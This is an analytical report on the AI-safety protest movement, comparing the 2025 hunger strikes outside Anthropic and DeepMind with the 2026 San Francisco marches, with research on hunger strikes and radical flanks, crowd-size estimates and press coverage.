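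The number of people fasting seems to matter less than one might expect. In 2013, some 30,000 California prisoners joined a hunger strike against solitary confinement. According to The Nation's *Starving for Justice*, they called it off when two state legislators promised a hearing. In Greece that year, the government agreed to grant bail to one hunger striker, Kostas Sakkas, two days after a doctor reported that he was in the final stage of life. Thousands of his supporters had marched through Athens, and the main left-wing opposition party had taken up his case. Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013) also concluded from the Guantánamo strikes that large numbers do not indicate success.

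The danger of death matters more. Scanlan told The Nation that the targets of hunger strikes do not want a martyr, and that "concessions are typically won" once a strike becomes that dangerous. Trazzi stopped after a week, long before that point. Reichstadter came closer, but Anthropic had made no public concession after 30 days of his strike.

*Achieving justice by starvation*, a master's thesis on another set of strikes reported in the media, sorts the outcomes into concession, surrender, death and forced end. It finds that coalition governments are more willing to concede, that strikers have slightly better chances in non-democracies, and that states learn from earlier hunger strikes how to avoid deaths. Companies can learn from earlier strikes too. Anthropic said very little in September 2025 and came to no obvious harm, which gave it little reason to respond differently when Elliot Callender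 began fasting outside its offices a year later.

### Why a company is different from a prison

Prisoners on hunger strike have leverage because the state is responsible for keeping them alive. The authorities must choose between conceding, force-feeding them and letting someone in their care die. *Hunger strike*, from the activist handbook Beautiful Trouble, describes the striker's side of this choice: "you refuse food until you are at death's door". Anthropic had no such responsibility for Reichstadter, who was free to leave and eat at any time. If he had collapsed, an ambulance crew would have looked after him.

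Most of the strikers in the study of health workers who were not in custody also differed from the AI fasters. They included farmers trying to keep their land, miners who expected to lose their jobs, and refugees denied basic rights. Their targets often had direct power over their lives and could fix the problem without anyone else's consent, whereas Hassabis and Dario Amodei could each stop only one company.

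American students' hunger strikes against their universities are closer precedents. The Dartmouth (2020) recounts fasts over racial justice and the working conditions of campus employees, and in the 1990s over the creation of ethnic studies programs. Like an AI company, a university is not a government, and its students are free to eat. But a university has to maintain a relationship with its students and their parents, and it can set up a program on its own authority.

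Gandhi's first political fast, in 1918, pressured private employers. Textile workers in Ahmedabad had been locked out for weeks and were gradually returning to work on their employers' terms, breaking a pledge they had made at his urging. He announced that he would not eat until they got a 35 percent raise or died fighting for it. According to Biggs, the two sides compromised after two days.

A fast can influence a company, but Gandhi had advantages that Reichstadter and Trazzi lacked. He was leading a labor dispute that had already disrupted the employers' business, and both sides knew him. The dispute was over the size of a raise, so the two sides could compromise on a figure. A hunger striker outside an AI company would be in a more similar position if many of its employees had already stopped work.

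### Experiments on extreme tactics

Even if a fast cannot force a company to act, it could still change how the public sees the cause. Most experiments on this question look at tactics that disrupt other people's lives. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. People were less supportive of movements that used extreme actions, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property, whether the cause was on the left or the right. In the experiments that examined the reasons most closely, people saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less connected to the movement, and identified with it less.

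The researchers defined extreme actions as ones that people perceive as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Sitting in a chair and refusing food is neither, so these results probably apply more to Stop AI's blockades than to the fasts.

The critic who had talked to Trazzi before his fast worried that the fasts would make the public associate AI protest more with Stop AI, which could hurt more moderate groups such as PauseAI. But *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found the opposite effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people.

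In the animal rights experiment, people first read about a group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied. The group wanted either to improve conditions on factory farms or to end all human use of animals. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The other experiment, on the climate movement, used a similar design.

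| Average support | When the first group was moderate | When it was radical |
|---|---|---|
| For the first group, by its tactics (animal rights) | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| For the first group, by its aims (animal rights) | 4.46 | 2.53 |
| For the moderate group, by the first group's tactics (animal rights) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| For the moderate group, by the first group's tactics (climate, different scale) | 69.31 | 73.15 |

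Radical tactics by one group made the moderates look more reasonable, but increased support for them by only about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. If you picked one person at random who had read about radical tactics and one who hadn't, the first would support the moderates more strongly only about 54 percent of the time. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group's tactics lost it about four times as much support as the moderates gained.

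The animal-rights group lost twice as much sympathy over its aims as over its tactics. If AI protest works similarly, Reichstadter may have lost more sympathy by demanding an unconditional halt than by fasting for it, and Trazzi was wise to ask for less. The comparison is loose, because most people eat meat every day and would have to give up much more to end all use of animals than to do without the next generation of chatbots.

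Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that showing people the two groups close together may have made them more likely to contrast the groups. Newspaper readers may not notice that there are two groups. Business Insider blurred the line between Reichstadter and Stop AI, and few of its readers would have known how PauseAI differed.

Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, points to a limitation of the experiments, which ensure that everyone sees the protest, whether moderate or extreme. In real life, extreme protests usually get far more coverage, so they might help a cause overall even if each person who sees one is a little less sympathetic. This is the best argument for the fasts as publicity. Four people with almost no money got articles in several countries, which they would have struggled to get by holding signs. But neither set of experiments tested a hunger strike, so nobody knows whether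 readers became more or less sympathetic.

### Whether a fast can be free of threat

Trazzi wanted to pressure Hassabis without portraying him as a villain. One commenter asked Samin whether any protest avoids implying that its target is doing something wrong. Samin answered that most protests attack a decision, but a hunger strike is designed to make the target look evil for letting someone suffer or die.

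In a 2022 interview for Faculti, the political theorist Guy Aitchison discusses the communicative, coercive and expressive roles of a hunger strike. Defenders of prisoners' hunger strikes have often played down coercion, treating the strikes as symbolic speech or as an exercise of the right to refuse medical treatment. More recently, philosophers have accepted that the strikes are coercive and asked when coercion is justified. Unlike a mugger, a hunger striker threatens his own life, so the threat works only on someone who has a reason to care whether he lives.

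Gandhi condemned the prison hunger strikes of suffragettes and Irish republicans as a kind of blackmail, but regarded his own fasts as appeals to the conscience of fellow Indians. His fast in Ahmedabad shows how hard it is to maintain this distinction. He said he was fasting to strengthen the workers' resolve, but the fast also put pressure on their employers.

A fast becomes a threat when ending it depends on someone else meeting a condition. Reichstadter said he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him, which made Amodei partly responsible for how long Reichstadter went hungry. Samuel Shadrach had promised only a minimum number of days, so no executive could end his fast by giving in. Trazzi's fast fell in between, because he made a demand of Hassabis but doesn't seem to have said that he would fast until Hassabis met it. A fast with a fixed end date can involve almost no threat,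 but it also gives the striker little leverage.

Coercion is sometimes justified. Few people object in principle when workers coerce their employers by striking. One test is whether the hunger striker is pressing the target to do something it already ought to do. Prisoners who starve themselves for medical care pass this test, but Anders Breivik, a Norwegian mass murderer who went on hunger strike for a better PlayStation, fails it. Reichstadter's request for a meeting passes fairly easily, since Amodei has said that AI companies have a duty to be honest about what is coming. Whether his demand for a halt passes depends on how dangerous Anthropic's work is. His willingness to starve has no bearing on that, since someone who believed that faster AI would cure cancer could also go on hunger strike to demand that Anthropic work faster.

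Another defense of the tactic is that hunger strikes give powerless people a way to take part in politics. Detention Landscapes, in a discussion of detained migrants, quotes Aitchison's description of the right to hunger strike as a "surrogate right to political action and participation". Reichstadter and Trazzi were much less powerless than detained migrants, since they could publish what they liked, lobby politicians and organize marches. But nobody outside the companies gets a vote on what Anthropic or DeepMind builds, and the fasters believed that the result could kill them. That complaint is real, but it is a better argument for demanding public control of AI than for fasting until one executive gives way.

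## Why the organizers turned from fasting to marching

Michaël Trazzi fasted in September 2025 and led the march in March 2026, so the change of tactic was largely his. Guido Reichstadter took part in the march, according to Futurism, but there is no sign that he organized it. Trazzi has given reasons for marching, but in his posts and invitations between the two protests he does not explain why he chose a march over another fast. Any fuller explanation has to be inferred.

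### What Trazzi said

Trazzi told Decrypt that a march shows people they are not alone. He also said that protest should happen where the employees are, so that pressure on a company comes from inside.

The point about employees does not explain the change, because it applied to the fasts too. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi addressed his opening statement to DeepMind's employees as well as its managers. If anything, a fast was a better way to reach them. Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic for most of the working day, for weeks, whereas the march took place on a Saturday. David Krueger, a computer science professor who spoke at the march, wrote in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that not many people were around. For a march in September 2026, Trazzi chose a Thursday morning and asked employees to join.

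His other reason better explains the change. Someone who worries about AI may assume that few others do, and a crowd is good evidence against that. The fasts had already done a little of this. Reuben Adams commented that part of their value was showing others that they could protest in public, which might build momentum. But he also found most of the comments on X and Reddit "pretty dire", and feared that the fasts had made AI risk look like a fringe issue. Another person fasting alone would probably have done little to change that impression.

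Stop The AI Race gave a different reason in the first version of its invitation, from February 2026. The group wrote that it had asked Demis Hassabis in September to commit to a conditional pause, and that he was now open to one. It concluded, "Public pressure works," so it would take the same request to Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei. This explains why the group wanted to protest again, but not why it wanted to march. If two hunger strikers had moved Hassabis, the obvious next step was to fast outside another company. Neither this invitation nor the later version the group published mentions that the September protest was a hunger strike.

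Trazzi did not think the fast had failed. After Hassabis told Bloomberg in January that he would favor a worldwide pause, Trazzi wrote that Hassabis had "finally agreed" to pause if everyone else did. In a report for the funding site Manifund around March 2026, Trazzi called that remark the main impact of his documentary. Many friends at DeepMind had sent him comments about the film. He assumed that people inside the company had watched it, and that this had either put pressure on Hassabis or led to the journalist's question.

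That was a guess, and Hassabis had been saying similar things for years. But Trazzi credited a film that employees watched, which suggests he thought reaching employees had worked. Someone who believed that would keep trying to reach them without seeing much need to fast again. Trazzi did not draw this conclusion in the report.

The organizers almost certainly called the march before Anthropic announced on February 24 that it had removed its commitment to pause development, and then used the announcement as an extra argument. Their first invitation refers to Davos as "last month", which dates it to February, but doesn't mention Anthropic's change of policy. They would hardly have left that out if it had already happened. Two days before the march, Trazzi wrote that it "comes after Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development", but the dates suggest that this wasn't the original reason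 for marching.

When Trazzi promoted another march in July, he referred readers to a comment explaining his theory of change, the steps by which protest was supposed to bring about a pause. This was almost four months after the March protest, so even a clear theory would be weak evidence of what he was thinking in February.

### Reasons he did not give

Trazzi had fasted partly to support Reichstadter's fast outside Anthropic, which was over by early 2026. He had also ended his own fast after a week, on medical advice, so the companies would have had little reason to expect a second one to last much longer.

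The number of companies was probably at least as important. A hunger striker can sit outside only one office, and Trazzi now wanted answers from three chief executives. A march could visit all three companies in an afternoon. To cover them with hunger strikes, Trazzi would have had to find two more people willing to fast, and he would have had to worry about their health as well as his own.

Trazzi also had more potential partners than in September. Around the turn of the year, Krueger's *Evitable* asked donors for up to $1.5 million for a new nonprofit that would "inform and organize the public" about the risks of AI. Krueger's group later joined the coalition behind the march. None of this proves why Trazzi turned to marching, but it would explain the change even if he still considered the fast a success.

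### What each tactic asks of people

The four people who fasted in September 2025 went without food for a combined total of at least 66 days. The march drew nearly 200 people for about four hours. Each additional hunger striker risks their health, so an organizer with a conscience can't try to recruit hundreds of them, as they could for a march.

Blocking doors also puts a heavy burden on a few people, as Wynd Kaufmyn's jail sentence showed. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that Stop AI had struggled to win support in San Francisco, even though public anger about data centers and AI risks was growing.

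The worries that might keep someone away from a march are much milder. *You should come to The AI Protest*, a post promoting the July march, described the march as "fully legal" and said police would escort it the whole way. The post discussed fears of being photographed, harming one's career, and being associated with people shouting "Quit Your Job." It advised employees of AI companies to bring coworkers, arguing that if ten came together, the story would be that employees had attended, and nobody would single out one of them.

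This helps explain what Trazzi said about pressure from inside. Employees could talk to a hunger striker, but joining the fast would have meant going without food outside their own workplace, whereas they could join a march on a day off. The post argued that they would be especially persuasive there because, unlike the nurses and artists in the crowd, they could say they were building the technology and still wanted it to slow down.

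But a protest that takes little sacrifice is also weaker evidence of how much each person cares. The same post recommended Gause's *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, which argues that legislators respond more when groups with few resources protest despite the difficulty. As the skeptical view, it listed Tufekci's *Twitter and Tear Gas*, which argues that movements can now use the internet to assemble huge marches without building the organization that kept older movements going. The movement behind a large march may therefore be more fragile than it looks.

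Krueger's account of the march partly supports that worry. He wrote that almost everyone had come because they knew someone who was going. He was also impressed that the organizers had attracted people who had mostly stayed away from earlier protests, such as PauseAI's, and guessed that timing and branding were the reason. If he is right, these people can't have come because the protest was a march, since PauseAI had already been holding lawful group protests for years.

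### Sam Kirchner and Stop AI's new messages

On July 24, 2025, Stop AI (2025) announced a protest outside OpenAI under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" The press release named Reichstadter, Sam Kirchner and Derek Allen as co-founders. That fall, after Reichstadter had left, the group elected Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, as its leader and began to emphasize extinction less. Hall told *The Daily Californian* that when people get too scared "they just kind of shut down".

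Kirchner apparently thought the group was abandoning its message. Morgan reports that he stormed out of a planning meeting in November, then came back and asked for access to the group's money. When the group refused, he allegedly hit Hall several times in the head. Hall said Kirchner told him, "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologized, but Stop AI expelled him.

Kirchner, who was 27, then disappeared. He missed a court date, and his bike and camping gear were gone from his house. People who knew him said he had been consumed by the fear that AI would harm his sister. A member of Stop AI warned the police that he might be a danger to people working at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its offices. Stop AI's members said they knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing when Morgan's profile appeared in late February 2026.

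Stop AI had begun to soften its message before Kirchner disappeared, and the change seems to have provoked the quarrel. His disappearance gave the group another reason to continue. Remmelt Ellen, one of its advisers, urged activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group now talked about surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses alongside extinction, because "we don't want the message to be all doom". For its last public event of 2025, Stop AI held a vigil at San Francisco City Hall, where members prayed for the lives of AI company employees as well as everyone else's.

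No source connects any of this to Trazzi's decision. It would have been a sensible reason to prefer a march with a published route, because security staff at AI companies now had more cause to worry about a lone protester who expected the end of the world. But Trazzi ran a separate group and did not adopt Stop AI's broader message. He still warned about extinction, and Krueger thought most of the marchers considered it quite likely that AI would kill everyone.

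### The London march and the Pentagon contract

On February 28, 2026, three weeks before the San Francisco march, PauseAI, a new British group called Pull the Plug and several other groups marched in London to the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The organizers said up to 500 people took part, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Pull the Plug said it aimed to "give ordinary people a say in how AI is used in our lives". Reichstadter had shared a post by Roger Hallam, a founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion, announcing the group's launch.

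Some of the marchers were uneasy about the alliance. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, philh (2026) described attending a protest for the first time with mixed feelings. philh believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, but was otherwise optimistic about AI and thought complaints about its water use were dumb. Many people who march against AI do so because of complaints like that.

The London marchers wanted Altman and Amodei to agree to a pause in principle, a phrase that also appears in the first San Francisco invitation. The two campaigns were evidently in touch or borrowing from each other. But the San Francisco march had almost certainly been announced by the time of the London march, and no source reports that Trazzi got the idea from London.

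The protest over OpenAI's Pentagon contract came later still, on March 3. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, and OpenAI had taken its place as the military's main AI supplier. About three dozen people gathered outside OpenAI at short notice, including members of QuitGPT, a group that wanted people to stop using ChatGPT. Platformer published two photographs of the protest credited to Trazzi, so he was probably there.

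The protesters were angry about many things, including data centers, billionaires and job losses. Krueger, who also attended, said he wanted a "broad anti-AI coalition", but Platformer's reporter doubted that the protesters had enough in common to form one. Most of those the reporter met used AI regularly, and several were loyal to Anthropic's Claude, so they were unlikely to join a march that would begin outside Anthropic 18 days later.

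QuitGPT still joined that march, so the contract may have increased the turnout, but it can't have been Trazzi's reason for calling the march. The protest also showed how hard it is to pressure a company through its staff. People who appeared to be OpenAI employees walked in and out past chants of "Quit your job!" and carefully avoided eye contact.

### Group protests before and after the fasts

The movement held group protests before the hunger strikes. In 2023 Elmore announced a PauseAI protest in seven locations across six countries, calling it the largest AI safety protest to date. Longterm Wiki lists another outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in February 2024, where one sign read "Quit your job at OpenAI." That May, PauseAI coordinated protests in 13 countries before the AI summit in Seoul. Trazzi's march therefore returned to a familiar method, under a new name and with a more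 specific demand.

Reichstadter didn't simply switch from fasting to marching either. Five weeks before his fast he was a contact for Stop AI's group protest at OpenAI, and six months after it he joined the march. Even while fasting alone, he cited a mass protest as his example. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, he said the Birmingham campaign of 1963, in which police arrested large numbers of schoolchildren protesting against segregation, led to the Civil Rights Act. By February 2026 he was recruiting, and told Morgan that the task was "finding a viable coalition of individuals who are willing to push back".

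Activists also did not give up on fasting. That same month, Kaufmyn told Morgan she wanted people to stand up to the billionaires behind AI "through civil disobedience, a hunger strike, however". Elliot Callender began his fast outside Anthropic eight months after the march.

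## How the march of March 21, 2026 was organized and how many came

Stop the AI Race advertised the march on Luma, an event sign-up site, and rewrote the page before the march. In the February version, which relied heavily on Dario Amodei's words, the group quoted his wish for "5 to 10 years" and wrote that he had told the Davos audience he would meet Demis Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. In the final version, the group quoted him as saying only that he would "figure something out" with Hassabis, which is closer to the transcript of their session.

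By then Stop The AI Race had also settled on a single question for Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk: "would you pause if every other major AI company in the world pauses?" This was a good choice because an executive can ignore a crowd's demand, but any reporter can ask him the question in an interview. Hassabis had answered a similar one that way in January.

On the February page, the organizers promised a march to "every major AI lab in San Francisco". But the route left out Google, which has offices in the city, presumably because they thought Hassabis had already "taken the first step".

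People could register on Luma or sign up anonymously on Partiful, another invitation site. The anonymous option would have suited employees of the companies who did not want colleagues to find their names on a guest list.

### The route

The march began at noon with a rally outside Anthropic at 500 Howard Street. The final timetable allowed half an hour of speeches there and another half hour at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street in Mission Bay. The marchers were then to spend 15 minutes at xAI's offices on 18th Street, in the Mission District, and finish at Dolores Park at 4 p.m. The February timetable had set aside no time for speeches.

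Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI and psychiatry, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that the marchers took thirty minutes to reach OpenAI and another forty to reach xAI. The walking therefore took almost as long as the timetable allowed for all the speeches, and most people who saw the march probably saw it while it was moving between offices.

Both invitations promised a nonviolent march. A police escort, which Alexander called friendly and professional, let the marchers walk in the street. By contrast, police had earlier arrested Stop AI members for blocking OpenAI's doors.

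One of the chants Alexander remembered, against an "AI surveillance state", had little to do with a pause. Platformer had reported the same words outside OpenAI on March 3, at the protest over its Pentagon contract. Someone also tried to start a chant of "You will not replace us!", but other marchers shushed them. That person may have been thinking of jobs, but white nationalists had chanted those words in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017.

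### The coalition and the speakers

Two days before the march, Trazzi named three people in the coalition: Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); David Krueger of Evitable; and Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley. He also expected representatives of PauseAI, QuitGPT and the political advocacy group Humans First. He did not list Stop AI, though some of its members marched.

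Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Soares and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US both gave speeches. Guido Reichstadter, whom Elmore had once thrown out of her group, marched too. Someone who wanted a treaty and someone who wanted a permanent ban could both ask three executives this question without breaking the law or giving up a larger goal.

Soares had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a book whose title fairly summarizes its argument about superintelligence. Transformer does not report what he or Elmore said that day.

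*Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, which Krueger published about two weeks later, describes Fithian's speech and his own in more detail. Several details confirm that he wrote it. The essay appeared in a newsletter called The Real AI, and Krueger's profile on a mirror of the LessWrong forum links his posts to that newsletter and calls Evitable his nonprofit. Common Dreams also describes him as Evitable's founder and an assistant professor at the University of Montreal. The essay mentions that its writer spoke to the Canadian parliament earlier that year, as Krueger did.

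Krueger thought Fithian gave the best speech of the day. Fithian had come straight from his son's birthday party and was visibly moved as he talked about how his children might have no future. He imagined telling his son, years later, about the adults who had protested so that the boy could grow up.

Krueger's speech attacked what he called "the lie of AI inevitability". A man shouting nearby distracted him at the start, but he thought it went well. He had made a similar argument to a committee of Canadian legislators, according to the record at openparliament.ca. There he rejected the common American claim that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. He said governments could get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and only a few companies are able to supply them. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody can stop AI, but it would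 require much more than the march called for, and none of the three executives could do it.

Krueger and Trazzi also described the marchers' message differently. According to Krueger, the marchers wanted the chief executives to say that they would gladly stop if governments solved the coordination problem. Trazzi wanted the companies to promise first. He told the local television station ABC7 that once everyone had agreed, "we can enforce this pausing of AI", but did not say who "we" were.

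### Counting the crowd

Published estimates of the turnout range from dozens to nearly 200. Campbell (2026) reported for ABC7 in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* that dozens of people had gathered outside Anthropic. Trazzi wrote the next day that nearly 200 people had marched, in a post reproduced in exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026).

| Source | Figure | What the figure covers |
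|---|---|---|
| Campbell, ABC7 | "Dozens" | People outside Anthropic, the first stop |
| Trazzi, in exchange4media | "Nearly 200" | People who marched |
| Stop The AI Race, Luma page | 189 | People listed as having gone |
| Krueger | About 150 | About 50 marchers who went on to the park, and "another hundred or so" |
| Transformer | "A few dozen" to "a couple hundred" | The whole crowd, as a loose range |

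The Luma figure probably counts sign-ups, though it looks the most exact. An early copy of the page lists "38 Going". Two days before the march, Trazzi linked to the page and expected about 140. Afterwards the page listed "189 Went". Nobody describes organizers checking names on the street, so the site most likely just changed "Going" to "Went" after the event.

Some people who sign up for a free event don't come, and others come without signing up. For this march, some people also used Partiful instead of Luma. If three-quarters of the 189 people registered on Luma came, that would be about 142 people. Trazzi's figure would then require nearly 60 more who had not registered there, while Krueger's would require eight. The three-quarters is a guess, but it shows how 189 registrations could fit either total.

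Trazzi may also have taken his number from the page, since "nearly 200" is a natural way to describe 189. Futurism gave the same figure and quoted one of his posts, so it may well have got the number from him. If so, several matching reports would all be based on one list of registrations.

Krueger's estimate is probably the best. He was there for the whole march and had as much reason as Trazzi to want a big crowd, yet he gave a lower number. ABC7's "dozens" may not be a mistake, because a reporter who came early might have seen well under 100 people. Transformer's writer thought everyone could have fitted comfortably into a couple of BART train cars, which also suggests 100 to 200 people. The turnout was probably about 150.

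Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported dozens of protesters, as ABC7 had. *Hundreds of protesters march to OpenAI & Anthropic offices in US* (Mudgal, 2026) summarized the Republic World article for a news app and changed "dozens" to "hundreds" without a new count.

### Whether it was the largest in US history

Trazzi announced that he had organized "the biggest AI Safety protest in US History". He was probably right if "AI safety" means preventing people from losing control of AI or a similar catastrophe.

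PauseAI had made a similar claim for its international protest in October 2023. A participant in San Francisco commented on *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* that 30 to 40 people had come. SFist's *A Stop the AI Race Protest* (2026) described Stop AI's demonstrations over the previous two years as small. The protest at OpenAI on March 3, 2026 drew about three dozen people. By Krueger's estimate, Trazzi's march was roughly four times as large as the 2023 San Francisco protest, and it would still hold the record if only 60 people had come.

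The claim is false if it covers every American protest about AI. Platformer reported that 200 people marched on Virginia's state capital against data centers in February 2026. Hollywood's writers and actors picketed the studios for months in 2023, partly over AI, in far greater numbers. Krueger acknowledged in a footnote that protests with other motives had probably been larger.

Trazzi was also right to limit the claim to the United States, because a march in London three weeks earlier was about twice the size of San Francisco's. PauseAI (2026) reported that more than 300 people marched there on February 28. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, attendance peaked at about 300, and the higher figure of 500 covers the whole day, including a public assembly held with the march.

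### How the press covered it

In a preview the day before the march, SFist complained that the organizers had not said what they wanted to accomplish during a pause, and wrote that getting every Chinese company to agree "seems impossible". The first complaint was fair. The second is a good reason to doubt that a pause would happen, but an executive could still say whether he would join one.

SFist also compared the march with San Francisco's protests in the early 2010s against the shuttle buses that carried tech workers to Silicon Valley. Those protesters blamed the industry for rents they were already struggling to pay, while most of Trazzi's marchers were worried about something that had not happened yet, which makes it harder to recruit neighbors.

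ABC7 reported the conditional demand correctly and quoted Trazzi on self-improving AI and extinction, but more than half of its article was about the White House's new framework for AI legislation. President Trump wanted Congress to strengthen protections for children and limit AI companies' liability. Ahmed Banafa of San Jose State University compared this to Section 230, the law that shields social media companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, accused Trump of having no interest in smart policy.

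Neither man is quoted on the conditional pause. Pairing the two stories gave viewers a reason to care about a fairly small protest, but it made the march look like part of an argument over federal regulation, although the marchers had come to question three companies.

Futurism presented the march as a sequel to Reichstadter's failed hunger strike and said the protesters wanted "a complete stop to AI development". It also said they wanted Amodei to commit to pausing, but left out the condition that everyone else pause too. This made Trazzi's demand sound much closer to Reichstadter's. exchange4media, an Indian site that mostly covers advertising and marketing, described the demand correctly under the subheading "A conditional pause, not a complete halt". Decrypt included Trazzi's explanation of why he wanted to protest where the companies' employees worked.

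Some outlets illustrated their stories with AI-generated pictures. Transformer describes one of a dense crowd around a pink-haired woman screaming into a megaphone in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner. It reports that the real marchers were mostly men, nearly all white, and very earnest. One marcher carried a sign demanding a pause from anyone not "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", the phrase OpenAI's board used when it briefly fired Altman in 2023. Trazzi's favorites included "you wouldn't download the torment nexus", which combines an old anti-piracy advertisement with a joke about companies building the things science fiction warned against. The signs were funny to people who followed the subject, but shoppers on Third Street would not have learned much about the danger from them.

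Transformer argued that protests about superintelligence with such hedged demands could draw only so many people. Alex McCoy of Humans First, one of the groups on Trazzi's list, told the site that talk of extinction was "not the message that is going to get hundreds of people to show up". The evidence mostly supports McCoy, since extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a poll the article cites. But Anton Leicht, a commentator the article quotes, worried that a movement that took up everybody's complaints would end up dropping extinction. A bigger crowd calling for a ban on data centers, for example, would not have been asking Trazzi's question.

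None of these outlets quotes a response from Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, and Amodei, Altman and Musk do not appear to have answered the question that weekend. Unlike during the 2025 hunger strikes, an executive who stayed silent did not have to explain why a man was starving outside his office.

### What Krueger thought went well and badly

Krueger wrote that everyone involved seemed to think the march had gone well. It had produced good photographs, videos and speeches and had got some media attention, and passing drivers had honked in support.

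He was less happy that all the flyers and promotion had brought in almost nobody who didn't already know another marcher, and compared it to getting people to see your band at a local bar. One reader of the LessWrong copy of the essay was a partial exception, and said they had come partly because Krueger was listed as a speaker.

The 2023 protest had the same weakness of drawing mostly people already in the Bay Area's AI safety and effective altruism circles. The attendee who counted 30 to 40 people knew about 80 percent of them from those circles, and concluded that PauseAI had not yet started an independent protest movement.

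That attendee also disputed Elmore's claim that the 2023 protests were cheap, at around $2,000 each excluding her salary. Many of the protesters had valuable skills, and the attendee put the value of their time at $100 an hour or more. At $100 an hour, 150 people marching for four hours in 2026 would have given up $60,000 worth of time. Others replied in 2023 that few protesters would otherwise have spent that Saturday afternoon earning money, and one said he would have paid to be there. They had the better argument about cost, but it doesn't show that the protest achieved anything.

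Krueger wrote that at Dolores Park he watched a group of friends tape a man to a tree for his birthday and cover him in liquids, powders and confetti. Hundreds of people were in the park that afternoon, far more than had marched, and he wondered how many would have joined the march if someone had found the right way to ask.

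## What the campaign changed

### Turnout after March

Stop The AI Race promised "the biggest march to end the AI race, ever" in its invitation to a second San Francisco march. The group moved the march from June 27, 2026, to July 11. People gathered outside OpenAI and walked to Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Estimates of the crowd range from about 200 to 400. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) gives no exact figure, and Sloan put the crowd in the "low hundreds". The march was therefore probably larger than the one in March, which drew about 150 people, and possibly twice as large. It may not have been the biggest ever, because the London march in February peaked at about 300.

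Some of the growth came from people with other complaints. Michaël Trazzi had expected about 200 people from 13 groups. Quoting Scott Alexander, he warned readers that about half the participants came from groups like those that oppose data centers. Alexander thought a protest like this had to draw on such groups. If Alexander was right about the split, between 100 and 200 of the July marchers came from the AI safety world, roughly as many as the whole March crowd. The campaign had started reaching strangers, as David Krueger had wanted, but it can't count all of them as supporters of a conditional pause.

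The organizers also asked Demis Hassabis their question again. They had skipped Google in March because of his remarks at Davos, but by the summer they evidently no longer thought those remarks were enough.

The next march was tiny. On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and within days Stop the AI Race had called a march on City Hall for Thursday, September 17. Its argument was that Amodei and Sam Altman had both asked for government help and Washington had not responded, so San Francisco should declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters for the local station KTVU. (Dreamforce is a large software conference.)

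The short notice and the weekday morning must explain much of the drop. Lack of public interest probably doesn't, since AI was widely covered in the news. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) announced the march alongside Amodei's essay and OpenAI's decision to postpone its stock market listing. The new demand was also weaker than the old one. A pause in one city would stop OpenAI and Anthropic, at least until they moved the work elsewhere, while Google DeepMind carried on in London and Alibaba in China. Trazzi had designed the earlier conditional pause to avoid this objection.

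On October 20, Stop the AI Race joined a national walkout organized by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and labor unions. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the group as one of 18 partners, along with Krueger's Evitable, the Women's March and National Nurses United. Activists rallied in 50 cities and on college campuses, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), but only about two dozen came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke there, in front of signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The protesters wanted a freeze on AI so that the public and Congress could set rules.

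A larger crowd came to Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, the day its shares began trading. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported more than 100 people and about four arrests. Krueger spoke, and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, was in the crowd. According to Malen's *Photos* (2026), the protesters wanted a ban on AI and on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successors. These demands are much closer to Stop AI's position than to Trazzi's.

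| Date, 2026 | Where | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 21 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | About 150 | A conditional pause |
| July 11 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | 200 to 400 | A conditional pause |
| September 17 | San Francisco, during Dreamforce | About two dozen | A pause enforced by the city |
| October 20 | OpenAI, as part of a national walkout | About two dozen | A freeze while Congress makes rules |
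| November 19 | Anthropic | More than 100 | A ban on AI and self-improving AI |

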